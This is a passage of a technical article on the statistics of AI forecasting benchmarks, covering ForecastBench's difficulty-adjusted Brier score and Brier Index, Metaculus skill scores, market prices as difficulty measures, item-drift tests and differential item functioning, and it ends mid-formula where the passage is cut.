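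*Evolving with Open Worlds* uses a cruder adjustment, subtracting each question's average score from each forecaster's score. For numeric questions, it takes the logarithm of a system's error divided by the geometric mean of all the systems' errors. Subtracting the average works well when the same forecasters answer nearly every question, but it ignores who took part. Suppose a very good forecaster with a score of 0.14 also entered round 1. That makes the round's average 0.16 and A's adjusted score 0. The average of B and R in round 2 is 0.135, so B's adjusted score is −0.005. B comes out ahead only because A was compared with stronger forecasters. The fixed-effects model still puts A ahead by 0.01.

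The main weakness of the fixed-effects model is its assumption that difficulty shifts every forecaster's score by the same amount. A single reference forecaster is not enough to check this. Suppose a second reference, T, scored 0.26 in round 1 and 0.18 in round 2. T's score fell by 0.08, while R's fell by only 0.04. The fixed-effects model uses the average fall, 0.06, and puts A ahead of B by 0.03. The mean-sigma method also allows the unit to change. Applied to the two references' scores, it gives u = 2 and v = −0.10, which converts B's 0.13 to 0.16, the same as A's score. A is therefore either clearly ahead of B or tied with B, depending on the assumption. A separate problem arises if the shift differs between people and models, because no single conversion then suits everyone.

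Subtracting difficulty also doesn't settle which questions should count most. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a test with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 about rare events that happen 5% of the time. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but says 50% on every coin toss, for an average Brier score of 0.125. Another says 5% on every rare event but scores 0.15 on the coin-toss questions, for an average of about 0.10. If we subtract the score from stating the base rate on each question, the forecasters get −0.024 and −0.05, so the second is still well ahead. Subtracting a fixed amount for each question can change the ranking only when forecasters have answered different questions.

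### An unbroken chain

The fixed-effects model can compare two forecasters who never answered the same question, but only if a chain of forecasters with overlapping questions connects them. Suppose the organisers retire R after round 2 and start a new reference in round 3. If no other forecaster was in both of those rounds, the later rounds have no link to the earlier ones, and collecting more data in the later rounds won't create one. The organisers therefore have to run the old and new references together for at least one round.

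Long chains are less reliable than short ones. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.005, a chain of nine has a standard error of 0.015, about the same as the yearly progress of the best LLMs on ForecastBench (0.016). Reference models also tend to forecast worse as their knowledge goes out of date, and the resulting errors all go in the same direction, unlike random errors.

ForecastBench depends on such chains. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, shares no questions with the superforecasters, who answered only in July 2024, and that the two are compared only through models in between. Good Judgment made this one of its objections, though it called the difficulty adjustment a serious attempt to deal with the problem.

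The chain has grown longer since then. According to Dominus, ForecastBench stops using a model to estimate difficulty once the model is more than a year past its training cutoff. The models that forecast alongside the superforecasters in July 2024 had earlier cutoffs, so they had all dropped out by July 2025. Any model that overlapped with them had dropped out by July 2026. A chain on dataset questions from July 2024 to August 2026 therefore needs at least three models in succession. Using many models at once reduces the random error, but they may all age in similar ways.

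### ForecastBench's difficulty-adjusted Brier score

ForecastBench originally ranked forecasters by their raw Brier scores, which was fair as long as everyone answered the same questions. In 2025, its researchers introduced a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, which subtracts the question's estimated difficulty from each raw score before averaging. They estimate difficulty in two ways.

The two-way fixed-effects model estimates the difficulty of dataset questions. For market questions on the Tournament leaderboard, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the price was 60% and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.16. A forecaster who said 70% has a raw score of 0.09 and, after subtracting the difficulty, an adjusted score of −0.07. A forecaster who said 50% has a raw score of 0.25 and an adjusted score of +0.09. A negative adjusted score means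 that the forecaster beat the market, which serves as the reference forecaster.

The adjusted score for market questions is still strictly proper, because the amount subtracted depends on the price and the outcome, and forecasters can't change either by changing their answer (unless they trade in the market). With fixed effects, a forecaster's answers slightly affect the estimated difficulty of a question, but the influence is negligible when hundreds of others have answered it.

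After averaging, ForecastBench adds back the average difficulty of all the questions, so the result looks like an ordinary Brier score. It does this separately for market and dataset questions and gives the two results equal weight. By August 2026, the superforecasters' score on 57 resolved market questions counted as much towards their overall result as their score on 521 dataset questions.

The Baseline leaderboard uses fixed effects for market questions too. The Forecasting Research Institute told Dominus that Tournament entrants could look up the latest price, so the market is a suitable standard for them but not for Baseline models. The choice also affects how much scores change later. Over five days in August 2026, the estimated difficulty of all 2,987 market questions changed on the Baseline leaderboard, because the fixed-effects model estimates all the effects together and new results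 can change any of them. None changed on the Tournament leaderboard, because the market's error is final once a question has resolved.

Kučinskas, Bastani and Karger tested the method by simulation in their 2025 report *ForecastBench: An Updated Ranking Methodology*. In a simulation, researchers know how good each forecaster is, so they can check whether a scoring method ranks them correctly. Dominus gives the results as rank correlations with the true order, where 1 is perfect. The difficulty-adjusted score got 0.91, Metaculus's Peer Score 0.81, a Brier skill score (which measures accuracy against a reference forecast) 0.78, and the raw Brier score 0.64.

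This is good evidence that adjusting for difficulty is much better than not adjusting, but weaker evidence about the top of the leaderboard. When forecasters range from very bad to very good, a method can reach 0.91 while getting the order of the best few wrong. A simulation also tests only the problems that the researchers put into it, though these included some awkward cases, such as rounds in which the market and the forecasters found different questions hard.

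### The Brier Index

ForecastBench calculates its published Brier Index, (1 − √score) × 100, from the difficulty-adjusted score. According to Kučinskas and colleagues, the superforecasters' overall score in March 2026 was 0.086, which gives an index of 70.6. Someone who gave 70.6% to every event that happened and 29.4% to every event that didn't would get the same index. The index is not the percentage of correct answers, because a forecaster who gave 51% to every event that happened and 49% to every event that didn't would be on the right side of 50% every time but have an index of 51.

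The index is not strictly proper, because a forecaster can gain by exaggerating when there are only a few questions. The researchers had claimed it was strictly proper because it always ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score, but they withdrew the claim on March 5. The same ranking is not enough, because forecasters have to choose their answers before they know the outcome. They therefore care about the average index over the possible outcomes, and the average of a square root is not the square root of the average.

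The incentive to exaggerate soon becomes small as the number of questions grows. In an example by Kučinskas and colleagues with ten independent questions, each with a true probability of 70%, the best answer is already very close to 70%. Luck has little effect on the average Brier score over many questions, so a forecaster who gets the best expected Brier score also gets nearly the best expected index. ForecastBench scores each model on hundreds of questions, which should make the distortion tiny. But this argument requires the questions to be largely independent, because a hundred questions that all depend on one election behave more like a single question.

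The ranking was never wrong, because ForecastBench averages the question scores and then converts the average. If it had converted each score before averaging, forecasters would have had a reason to answer every question with 0% or 100%.

Converting Brier scores to the index changes the apparent rate of progress. An improvement of 0.01 in the Brier score adds more to the index at the top of the scale than in the middle, so a trend that is straight on one scale curves on the other. In March 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues extended a straight line to estimate when LLMs would catch up with superforecasters. Using the same forecasts, they got March 2027 with the Brier score and May 2027 with the index. They had no strong evidence that a straight line suited either scale.

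### Why the superforecasters' index fell

The superforecasters' published index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, even though their forecasts can't change. Dominus traced the drop to the average difficulty that ForecastBench adds back before taking the square root.

On the 57 market questions that had resolved, the superforecasters had a raw Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003. Their adjusted score, d, is the difference, −0.0173. Let C be the average difficulty of all the market questions that have resolved so far, from every round. The published index is then

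100 × (1 − √(d + C)).

We can calculate C from the published figures. An index of 80.3 means that √(d + C) was 0.197, so d + C was 0.0388 and C was about 0.056. An index of 75.6 means that d + C was 0.0595 and C was about 0.077. ForecastBench's own list of question difficulties, which Dominus checked separately, also averages 0.077. So the superforecasters' index fell because questions from other rounds, most of which they never saw, had been harder for the market.

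The table shows how the change in C affected the other scores. The index of a forecaster who exactly matches the market depends only on C. The adjusted scores for the best AI system come from applying the same formula to its published index, which was 75.8 in April, according to Good Judgment, and 76.6 in August.

| Market questions on the Tournament leaderboard | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
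| Average difficulty (C) | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters, adjusted score | −0.017 | −0.017 |
| Superforecasters, index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Forecaster who matches the market, index | 76.3 | 72.3 |
| Best AI system, adjusted score | +0.002 | −0.022 |
| Best AI system, index | 75.8 | 76.6 |

The best AI system's adjusted score, where lower is better, improved by 0.024, from slightly worse than the market to clearly better. Its index rose by only 0.8 points because C, the index's anchor, had moved since April. If C had stayed at its April level, the index would have risen from 75.8 to about 81.5.

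A rise in C also narrows the gaps between forecasters. The square root is steeper for small numbers, so good forecasters lose more index points than bad ones. The superforecasters' lead over a forecaster who matches the market shrank from 4.0 points to 3.3, even though neither adjusted score had changed.

C is the same for everyone on any one date, so it doesn't affect that date's ranking, but it causes problems when comparing an index published in April with one published in August. A plot of the leaderboard's history should also start after March 4, 2026, because that is when the same columns in the data file switched from Brier scores to index values.

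Fixing ForecastBench's C permanently at one value would not quite work either, because subtracting difficulty can still leave a negative number, which has no real square root. For example, a perfect forecaster, though none exists, would have an adjusted score of −0.1003 on the superforecasters' 57 questions, and adding a C of 0.077 would leave it negative. For comparisons over time, it is simpler to quote the adjusted score itself, as Dominus recommends.

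### The Metaculus skill score

Metaculus compares models using head-to-head scores, which depend only on the ratio of two forecasters' probabilities. If one model gives 60% to what happened and another gives 50%, the first is 18 points ahead. If they give 30% and 25% on a harder question, the gap is still 18 points. Difficulty therefore cancels out when it reduces both probabilities by the same proportion.

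The two-way fixed-effects model can also be applied to log scores, by treating each score as the sum of an AI model's skill and a question's easiness. Subtracting two models' scores on the same question cancels the easiness and leaves the difference in skill. Metaculus uses these differences to give each model a single skill score, with GPT-4o's set to 0. The choice of reference model is arbitrary, and Metaculus picked GPT-4o because it had made the most forecasts of any of its bots as of February 2025. If one model is 12 points better than GPT-4o on the questions they share, and a newer model is 5 points better than that one, the newer model's skill score should be about 17, even if it and GPT-4o never answered the same question.

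Many comparisons between models have to be indirect because Metaculus counts only the forecasts a model makes in the year after its first one, to limit the effect of outdated knowledge. GPT-4o was already forecasting in February 2025, so its forecasts stopped counting by February 2026 at the latest. Models released since then can be compared with GPT-4o only through other models.

Logarithmic scores let Metaculus put yes/no, multiple-choice and numeric questions on one scale, because the difference between two forecasters' scores depends only on the ratio between their probabilities or densities. On numeric questions, forecasters give a probability density, which depends on the units. The density for a price in dollars is a hundred times the density for the same price in cents, but the ratio between two forecasters' densities is the same in both. Some formats will still produce larger gaps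 between forecasters' scores than others.

The assumption of a common shift can fail here too. If GPT-4o assigns 97% probability to the outcome that occurred, no model can be more than 3 percentage points ahead of it on that question. A batch of easy questions therefore narrows the differences between the models' skill scores.

Fixing GPT-4o at 0 avoids the problem with ForecastBench's index, since harder questions don't automatically move everyone's score. The scores can still change a little as new comparisons come in. The human performance lines on Metaculus's graph can also move, because they are running averages over all the questions that both people and bots have answered since the first model started.

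Metaculus's bot tournaments use human forecasters, the Pros, as the reference. According to Wilson, the bot team scored −20.0 points per question against the Pros in the second quarter of 2025 and −0.3 in summer 2026. The two seasons had different questions, so the comparison relies on the Pros. Since they make new forecasts each season, their knowledge doesn't go out of date like an old model's. But people can improve, perhaps by using AI themselves, and the team's members may change. If the Pros were better in 2026 than in 2025, the difference of about 20 points understates the bots' improvement.

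### Is a market price a sound measure of difficulty?

There are two ways to measure a question's difficulty from its market price, m. The first is m(1 − m), which can be calculated before the outcome is known. The second, which ForecastBench uses, is the squared error of the price once the outcome is known.

The first method needs prices to be well calibrated. The largest test of this so far, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026 by Michael Gilead's team at Tel Aviv University, analysed 1,014,122 forecasts on 12 subjects over a decade from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. Three of these sites also supply ForecastBench's market questions. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), the forecasts were made hours to years in advance, and events with a given forecast probability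 happened at about that rate.

Some subjects have consistent errors that the average doesn't show. *Study from Tel Aviv University* (Blizovsky, 2026, in Hebrew) reports that the probabilities were too high for military conflicts, international relations and technology, and too low for elections. Suppose conflict questions priced at 30% happen only 20% of the time. The price implies an average squared error of 0.21, but the real average is 0.2 × 0.49 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.17, so the questions are easier than the price suggests. If election questions priced at 30% happen 40% of the time, the real average is 0.25, so they are harder than the price suggests. In both cases the price is off by 0.04, more than two years of progress at ForecastBench's estimated rate. Organisers who use prices to balance their rounds should therefore also balance the subjects.

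These errors affect ForecastBench's method less, because squared error depends on actual outcomes, but they still have some effect. In the conflict example, a forecaster who knows about the bias and says 20% instead of 30% gains 0.01 per question on average. If the share of such questions in a round rose from 10% to 40%, that forecaster's adjusted score would improve by 0.003 with no change in skill.

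More importantly, ForecastBench needs markets to stay equally accurate from round to round, and calibration can't establish that. A market that priced every question at the base rate would be perfectly calibrated but easy to beat. If traders become better informed, perhaps because they use better AI models, every forecaster's adjusted score gets worse by the same amount. Adjusted scores improve if a round draws more of its questions from markets with few traders.

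The timing of the price also affects adjusted scores. ForecastBench shows forecasters on the Tournament leaderboard a price from about ten days before forecasts are due, but measures question difficulty with the price on the due date. On 3,175 resolved questions for which Dominus had both prices, the shown price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the later price 0.0767. A forecaster who copies the shown price therefore gets an adjusted score of about +0.008. This penalty would be larger in a round with more news during those ten days. Forecasters who can search the web may avoid it by looking up the current price.

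Finally, subtracting the market's error is fair only if questions that are harder for the market are harder for everyone by the same amount. Dominus found that when the market's squared error on a question was 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's was only 0.067 higher. This could mean that the adjustment gives forecasters too much credit on hard questions, but chance alone could also produce such a figure. Suppose all questions are equally hard to forecast, and on each one the market's probability is 95% and the average forecaster's is 80%. When an event happens, their squared errors are 0.0025 and 0.04. When it doesn't, they are 0.90 and 0.64. The market's error is then higher by 0.90 and the forecaster's by 0.60, a ratio of 0.67.

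Dominus's comparison of certain and uncertain markets is more convincing because it sorts questions by price, which doesn't depend on the outcome. The spread was 0.035 for the average forecaster but only 0.013 among the 90 entries that beat the market or were statistically level with it. If a fifth of a round's questions moved from the most certain group to the least certain, the average forecaster's adjusted score would improve by about 0.007, but the leading forecasters' by less than 0.003. Dominus estimated that correcting for the mix of prices in the superforecasters' 57 questions would change their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

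The market is therefore a reasonable yardstick for the best forecasters but a worse one for the rest, who are further from it and whose scores depend more on the mix of questions. A long-term change in the market's accuracy is harder to rule out. Organisers could look for one by running a few unchanged models on the market questions in every round without showing them the market price. If those models' adjusted scores got steadily worse, the market might have improved, or the models' knowledge might have gone out of date.

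## How can drift be detected when each question is asked only once?

Linking any two rounds requires assuming that either a reference forecaster's skill or a question family's difficulty stayed the same. Exam boards make a similar assumption about the anchor items they carry over from year to year, and psychologists have developed tests to check it.

### Item drift in school tests

Item drift is a change over time in an item's difficulty or discrimination. Albano and Rodriguez (2012), in *Multilevel Modeling of Item Parameter Drift*, treat it as a kind of differential item functioning in which the groups took the test on different dates. An item has drifted only if test-takers of the same ability do better or worse on it than before. If this year's test-takers are more able, more of them will get the item right even without drift.

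Bock, Muraki and Pfeiffenberger (1988), in *Item Pool Maintenance in the Presence of Item Parameter Drift*, looked for drift in five administrations of a US physics test. They compared a model with no drift to models in which each item's difficulty changed linearly, along a curve or freely. The linear model fitted best. Over ten years, some topics became harder relative to others as schools changed what they taught, but Bock and colleagues found no drift in discrimination.

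The simplest test for drift compares two estimates of each item's difficulty, one from each date. Huynh and Meyer (2010), in *Use of Robust z in Detecting Unstable Items in Item Response Theory Models*, describe a version that copes well with outliers. After putting both sets of estimates in the same unit, let D be the change in an item's difficulty. Its robust z is

z = (D − median of all D) / (0.74 × IQR).

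The interquartile range (IQR) is the width of the middle half of the changes. If the changes follow a bell curve, 0.74 × IQR is approximately their standard deviation, and a few extreme items hardly affect this estimate. Analysts usually flag items with a z beyond ±1.96. For discrimination, D is the change in its logarithm.

Subtracting the median change in difficulty removes any change that the items share. Gonulates's *Item Parameter Drift* reproduces Huynh and Meyer's example data, in which the difficulty estimates of all 40 right-or-wrong items fell between the two dates, by a median of about 1.2. The method treats this shared fall as a difference between the two scales and flags only items whose estimates moved unusually far, such as one that fell by 2.9.

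The likelihood-ratio test fits the whole model twice. In the procedure from *Guide to IRT Invariance Tests in R* (2020), the first fit gives every item the same parameters at both dates but lets the two groups differ in ability. The second fit frees one item's parameters and uses all the other items as anchors. The test statistic is

G² = 2 × (ln L_free − ln L_fixed),

where L is the probability of the observed responses under the fitted model. If the item has not drifted, G² follows a chi-square distribution. With two freed parameters, difficulty and discrimination, it exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time.

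A running control chart checks for drift as new data arrive. Veerkamp and Glas (2000), in *Detection of Known Items in Adaptive Testing with a Statistical Quality Control Method*, borrowed it from factories to catch exam items that had leaked and so become easier. For the Rasch model, the chart's value after batch t is

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + (b₁ − b_t)/SE − k).

Here b₁ is the item's original difficulty, b_t is the latest estimate and SE is the standard error of their difference. S starts at zero, and the chart signals drift when S exceeds a threshold h. *Item Parameter Estimation and Item Fit Analysis* (Glas, 2009) reports that k = 0.5 and h = 5 worked well. With these values, if an item stays 1.5 standard errors easier than it was originally, S grows by 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 with each batch and passes 5 at the sixth.

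Small drifts are hard to detect this way. Glas simulated a chart that tracked difficulty and discrimination together, with 1,000 test-takers in each batch. After four new batches, one setting of the chart had flagged 99% of the items that had become 0.6 easier, but only 35% of those that had become 0.2 easier. It also flagged 5% to 10% of the stable items. *Detection of item parameter drift over multiple test administrations* (2004) found that methods that fit a trend over time detect drift more often than the chart.

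Large samples create the opposite problem, because the tests then flag changes too small to matter. Albano and Rodriguez analysed 60,000 pupils' answers to eight questions about safety at school, from surveys in 2004, 2007 and 2010. The drift was statistically significant (p < 0.0001), but no question moved by more than 0.09 in log-odds per survey, and researchers usually start to worry at 0.5. An analyst should therefore set a minimum size of drift as well as a significance level.

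None of these tests can detect a change that affects every item equally. In the school survey, the average answer became more positive by 0.15 in log-odds per survey, and the model attributed this to pupils feeling safer. The data would look the same if all eight questions had instead become easier to agree with.

*Investigating Drift Displacement in Rasch Item Calibrations* points out that drift in some items can also make stable items look unstable. Suppose four of ten items become 0.5 easier, and the software sets the average difficulty to zero at both dates. The true average has fallen by 0.2, so the software adds 0.2 to every item. The four items appear only 0.3 easier, and the six stable ones appear 0.2 harder.

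### One outcome per question

All three tests need at least two difficulty estimates for the same item. A forecasting question provides only one, because asking it again later makes it a different item.

Treating a template as one item and comparing its scores from month to month doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the template is "Will inflation in Canada be higher next month?", the true probability is 80% in both May and June, and 500 forecasters all say 80%. If the May question resolves yes and the June question resolves no, everyone's Brier score goes from 0.04 to 0.64. A test that treated the 500 scores as independent evidence would show large drift, even though only the outcome changed. Adding forecasters would make this false result look more certain.

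### The question family as the unit

Test designers faced a related problem when they started using software to write exam items, because trying out thousands of new items one by one is expensive. Glas and van der Linden, in *Computerized adaptive testing with item cloning*, proposed a model in which each item belongs to a family and each family has its own distribution of difficulty. Geerlings, Glas and van der Linden (2011), in *Modeling Rule-Based Item Generation*, extended the model by predicting a family's average difficulty from the rules used to write its items. In a statistics exam, one rule might be that the solution requires Bayes' theorem, while the story around the problem can vary freely. Geerlings and colleagues applied their model to 1,350 children's answers to 33 picture puzzles from 11 families.

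Geerlings and colleagues note that new items from a family need no trial if earlier items give a good enough estimate of the family's distribution. This is useful for forecasting, where no fair trial is possible. A family of inflation questions, for example, would have a fixed threshold and horizon, while the country and month would vary.

Their model assumes that a family's distribution stays the same. To allow for drift, we can add a second equation:

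b_j = μ_t + e_j, where e_j has a standard deviation of τ,

μ_t = μ_(t−1) + d_t, where d_t has a standard deviation of ω.

In the first equation, the difficulty of question j in round t is the family's mean in that round, μ_t, plus noise. In the second, noise moves the mean from one round to the next. Both noise terms follow a bell curve with a mean of zero. If ω is zero, the family never drifts.

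The noise e_j includes both real differences between questions and the luck of the outcome, which all forecasters share. With n independent questions in a round, the standard error of the round's average difficulty is at least τ/√n, no matter how many forecasters answer.

The standard tests then use family means instead of item difficulties. The robust z statistic shows which families' means have shifted unusually far compared with the others. A likelihood-ratio test compares a model in which a family's mean is fixed with one in which it follows a trend, and a control chart can track the mean from round to round.

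### A monthly inflation family

Suppose a benchmark's organisers ask every month, for each of 25 countries, whether inflation will be higher next month. They estimate each question's difficulty in Brier points with the fixed-effects model, and these difficulties have a standard deviation of 0.20 within a month. The standard error of a month's average is therefore 0.20/√25, or 0.04. The averages for the first four months are 0.18, 0.22, 0.17 and 0.19. Their mean is 0.19, with a standard error of 0.02.

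In round 5 the average rises to 0.27, which is 0.08 above the earlier mean. The standard error of that difference is √(0.04² + 0.02²), or 0.045, so z is 1.8 and the rise could still be luck. In round 6 the average is 0.29. Rounds 5 and 6 together average 0.28, which is 0.09 above the earlier mean, with a standard error of 0.035. That gives a z of 2.6, so the family has probably become harder.

The table continues the example for two more rounds. The control chart uses k = 0.5, with the sign reversed to detect rising difficulty. The last column shows the hierarchical model's estimate of the family's mean, assuming the mean typically moves by 0.02 a month.

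| Round | Average difficulty of the 25 questions | Control chart | Estimated family mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.27 | 1.3 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 3.0 | 0.24 |
| 7 | 0.28 | 4.5 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 0.28 | 6.0 | 0.27 |

The chart passes 5 in round 8, two months after the simple comparison detected the change. The chart is slower because its threshold is set high to limit false alarms when organisers check the family every month.

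The estimated mean moves only part of the way towards each new average, because some of the change is probably luck. Before round 5, the variance of the mean is 0.02² from the earlier estimate plus 0.02² for possible movement, or 0.0008. The new average has a variance of 0.04², or 0.0016. The estimate therefore moves 0.0008/(0.0008 + 0.0016), or one third, of the way from 0.19 to 0.27.

These calculations assume that the 25 questions are independent, but a jump in the oil price could surprise forecasters in many countries at once. If the difficulties of any two questions in a month have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the month's average is

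τ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard error from 0.04 to 0.074. The z-score for rounds 5 and 6 then drops from 2.6 to 1.4, which is no longer good evidence of drift. Adding more countries would not help much, so the organisers would have to wait for more months of data.

Organisers can group one-off questions by source, topic and horizon, but the questions in each group differ more, so drift takes longer to detect. A group's average may also change just because the question writers picked different events.

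### What the Forecasting Proficiency Test shows

The Forecasting Proficiency Test provides a rare direct retest. Setti and colleagues asked people the same questions in the first and last of seven waves, before the outcomes were known, and compared the items' parameters. They report "reasonable stability" after a month, though they also say the waves were a week apart, which would make the gap about six weeks. The slides plot the comparison but give no numbers in the text.

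This suggests that the parameters reflect the questions and not just one week's answers. But both waves used the same questions with the same outcomes, so any luck in the outcomes affected both sets of estimates equally. The next question from the same template would have a new outcome, and its parameters could be quite different. A month is also too short to show how a family would behave after a financial crisis or a change in how a government collects its statistics.

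The retest did not measure discrimination, which the researchers fixed at 1 for every item because they would have needed more people to estimate it reliably. The forecasters were all people, who can keep up with the news between waves.

### Reference models that grow old

The difficulty estimates in the inflation example come from a fixed-effects model, which assumes that each forecaster's ability stays constant. A language model's forecasts tend to get worse as its knowledge goes out of date, and the fixed-effects model treats this as an increase in question difficulty. Suppose a reference model R scores 0.14 in a round where it would have scored 0.12 with up-to-date training data. The fixed-effects model then overestimates the difficulty of the questions by 0.02, and overestimates the ability of every newcomer linked through R by the same amount. That error is more than a year of progress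 at ForecastBench's estimated rate of 0.016 per year.

Using several reference models of different ages doesn't solve this. Suppose every model loses κ Brier points a year after its cutoff date, c. A model with an ability effect α then has an expected score in round t of

α + γ_t + κ(t − c) = (α − κc) + (γ_t + κt),

where γ_t is the true difficulty of the round. The two sides are equal, so no amount of data can tell them apart. On the left, models age. On the right, they don't, but the questions get harder by κ every year, and a model with a cutoff one year later is better by κ.

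Both benchmarks limit the problem with their one-year rules, but the year starts at a model's training cutoff on ForecastBench, according to Dominus, and at the model's first forecast on Metaculus. A model that starts forecasting six months after its cutoff can therefore be 18 months out of date before Metaculus stops counting its forecasts, though the recent news in its prompts should reduce the effect.

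ForecastBench's rule depends on the cutoff dates that developers publish. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* notes that some developers, such as Mistral, don't publish any. The release date could be used instead, but it is later than the true cutoff, so a model would stay in the difficulty estimates for too long. The problem doesn't arise for market questions on the Tournament leaderboard, where difficulty comes from the market price.

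These one-year rules keep very old models from distorting the scale, but errors still build up. Suppose every model's accuracy falls by 0.01 in its first year, and the organisers replace their reference model each year, running the old and new ones together for one round. The questions appear to get 0.01 harder each year, so after two years newcomers look 0.02 better than they are, even though no reference model was ever more than a year old. The rules work well only if models lose little accuracy in their first year.

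It is unclear whether that is true. The best available evidence comes from Zhang and Stadie, who found that four of five leading models performed worse after their cutoffs. The largest decline was 0.061, equal to almost four years of progress at ForecastBench's rate. But the later questions may also have been harder, so the decline can't be treated as a yearly rate of ageing.

The organisers could get a better estimate by running the same model twice on every question, once from memory and once with a summary of current news. Both versions face the same questions, so subtracting one score from the other cancels out their difficulty. If the version without news is 0.01 worse in the first round and 0.03 worse a year later, it has lost about 0.02 relative to the other, provided that the news is equally useful in both rounds. The true loss could be larger, since the version with news may have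 got worse too. ForecastBench already uses a similar design for another purpose, running its own models with and without the market price in the prompt.

Organisers can also add a reference forecaster that doesn't become outdated. For the inflation family, this could be a simple formula that forecasts the share of the past 60 months in which inflation rose. Its method never changes, and it always uses current data. If R falls 0.02 further behind such formulas across many families, the most likely explanation is that R has become outdated. However, a formula can't forecast one-off events, and it may do badly in a crisis that R could have recognised from the news.

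### What to do after finding drift

When reference forecasters provide the link, a drifting family does little harm, because the fixed-effects model estimates a separate difficulty for every new question. Drift matters more when the families provide the link. *Item Recalibration and Stability* points out that drift changes ability estimates only if it changes the average difficulty of the items a person gets. In an exam, if 3% of the items become harder by 1 in log-odds, the estimates move by only 0.03. If the inflation family makes up 25 of the 250 questions in a link and becomes 0.09 harder, the link is off by 0.009. This small error equals about half a year of progress on ForecastBench.

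The usual remedy is to drop the drifting family from the link while still scoring forecasters on its questions. He and Cui (2020) recommend dealing with outlying items before linking two tests, because these items can distort the conversion between the scales. But dropping too many items also causes errors. Steedle (2022) found this in *Finding Stability* by linking a form of the ACT, a US college admissions test, to itself using results from two different years, so he knew what the correct link was.

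One method, Lord's chi-square test, removed an average of 7 of the 19 English anchor items and had an average error of 0.46 points. The ACT's own method, which flags only changes that are unusual by historical standards, removed fewer than one item on average and had an error of 0.35. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Procedures to Detect Item Parameter Drift* (Donoghue and Isham, 1996) had found Lord's test the most effective in an earlier simulation, but with more than 2,000 test-takers the test flagged many changes that did not matter. *Item Parameter Drift as an Indication of Differential Opportunity to Learn* (Sukin, 2010) calls the decision to drop items difficult, partly because dropping them can change the mix of topics among the anchor items.

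If the organisers know when and why a family changed, they can keep it and estimate a new mean from that date. Suppose a statistics office starts publishing inflation figures a week earlier, so that forecasters know more when they answer. The questions before and after the change form two families. Each family can link rounds within its own period, but other families or reference forecasters have to connect the two periods. If the change is gradual, the organisers can instead include a trend in the model, as Bock and colleagues did for physics items.

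If enough of a benchmark changes at once, it is better to start a new version of the scale. Dominus reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced updated dataset questions for ForecastBench in autumn 2026, along with a new type of question with numerical answers. That would be a natural point for a new version. The organisers could have the same forecasters answer questions from both the old and new templates for several rounds, then publish the conversion between the two scales with its margin of error.

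The new version also needs its own name and its own columns in the data files. When ForecastBench put the Brier Index in its old columns, the values jumped about a thousandfold, which was too large a change to mistake for progress. But a new version of the same scale might move scores by only 0.02, which would look like a year of good progress.

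## Do questions work the same way for people, older models and newer models?

Tests for drift check whether difficulty changes between dates, but a question can also be harder for one group of forecasters than for another on the same date. The fixed-effects model and ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment don't account for this, because they give each question a single difficulty for everyone. If multiple-choice questions are especially hard for AI models, for example, a round with more multiple-choice questions will make the models look worse compared with people, even if nobody's forecasting has changed.

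### Differences in ability and differences in the question

A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) when forecasters from different groups get systematically different scores on it despite having the same ability. A gap between the groups' average scores does not by itself show DIF, since one group may be better at forecasting, a difference in ability that psychologists call "impact".

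Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, found a clear case of impact without DIF. They analysed 81 models' results on HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. Closed models averaged 0.78 and open models 0.51, but no prompt showed significant DIF between the two groups. Within the limits of what their test could detect, closed and open models with the same overall ability were about equally likely to pass any given prompt.

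DIF can be uniform or non-uniform. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, define the two forms with the two-parameter model. At the same ability θ, the log-odds of a correct answer differ between the groups by

δ + γθ.

If γ is zero, one group has the same advantage at every level of ability, and the DIF is uniform. Otherwise the advantage changes with ability. For instance, with δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.25, the advantage in log-odds is 0 at an ability of −2, 0.5 at an ability of 0, and 1 at an ability of 2.

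Separating DIF from impact requires some questions that work the same way for both groups. In an example from Wallin and Huang, three of five questions are equally hard for both groups, and the other two are easier for one group, by 0.6 and 0.8 in log-odds. If an analyst wrongly assumes that the question with the 0.8 advantage works the same way for both groups, that group will look 0.8 more able than it is, and the three questions that are equally hard will look 0.8 harder for it. This analysis predicts exactly the same responses as the correct one, so collecting more responses won't reveal the mistake.

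Analysts often avoid this problem by assuming that most items have no DIF, so the median difference between the groups is zero. This assumption gives the right answer in the example, but it would fail if most of a benchmark's questions favoured one group.

### The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio

The Mantel-Haenszel test compares two groups within bands of similar ability. It requires right-or-wrong answers, so we count a forecast as right if it gave the actual outcome a probability above 50%. Suppose 100 people and 100 models answer one question, and we sort each of them into a lower or higher band by their scores on other questions.

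| Ability | People right | People wrong | Models right | Models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 40 | 40 | 5 | 15 |
| Higher | 18 | 2 | 60 | 20 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 65 | 35 |

The question was harder for the models than for people of the same ability. In the lower ability band, 50% of the people and 25% of the models answered correctly. In the higher band, 90% of the people and 75% of the models did. The models had more correct answers overall, 65 against 58, only because more of them were in the higher band.

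To measure the difference, let A and B be the numbers of people in a band who were right and wrong, C and D the same numbers for models, and N the band's total. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is

α = Σ(AD/N) / Σ(BC/N),

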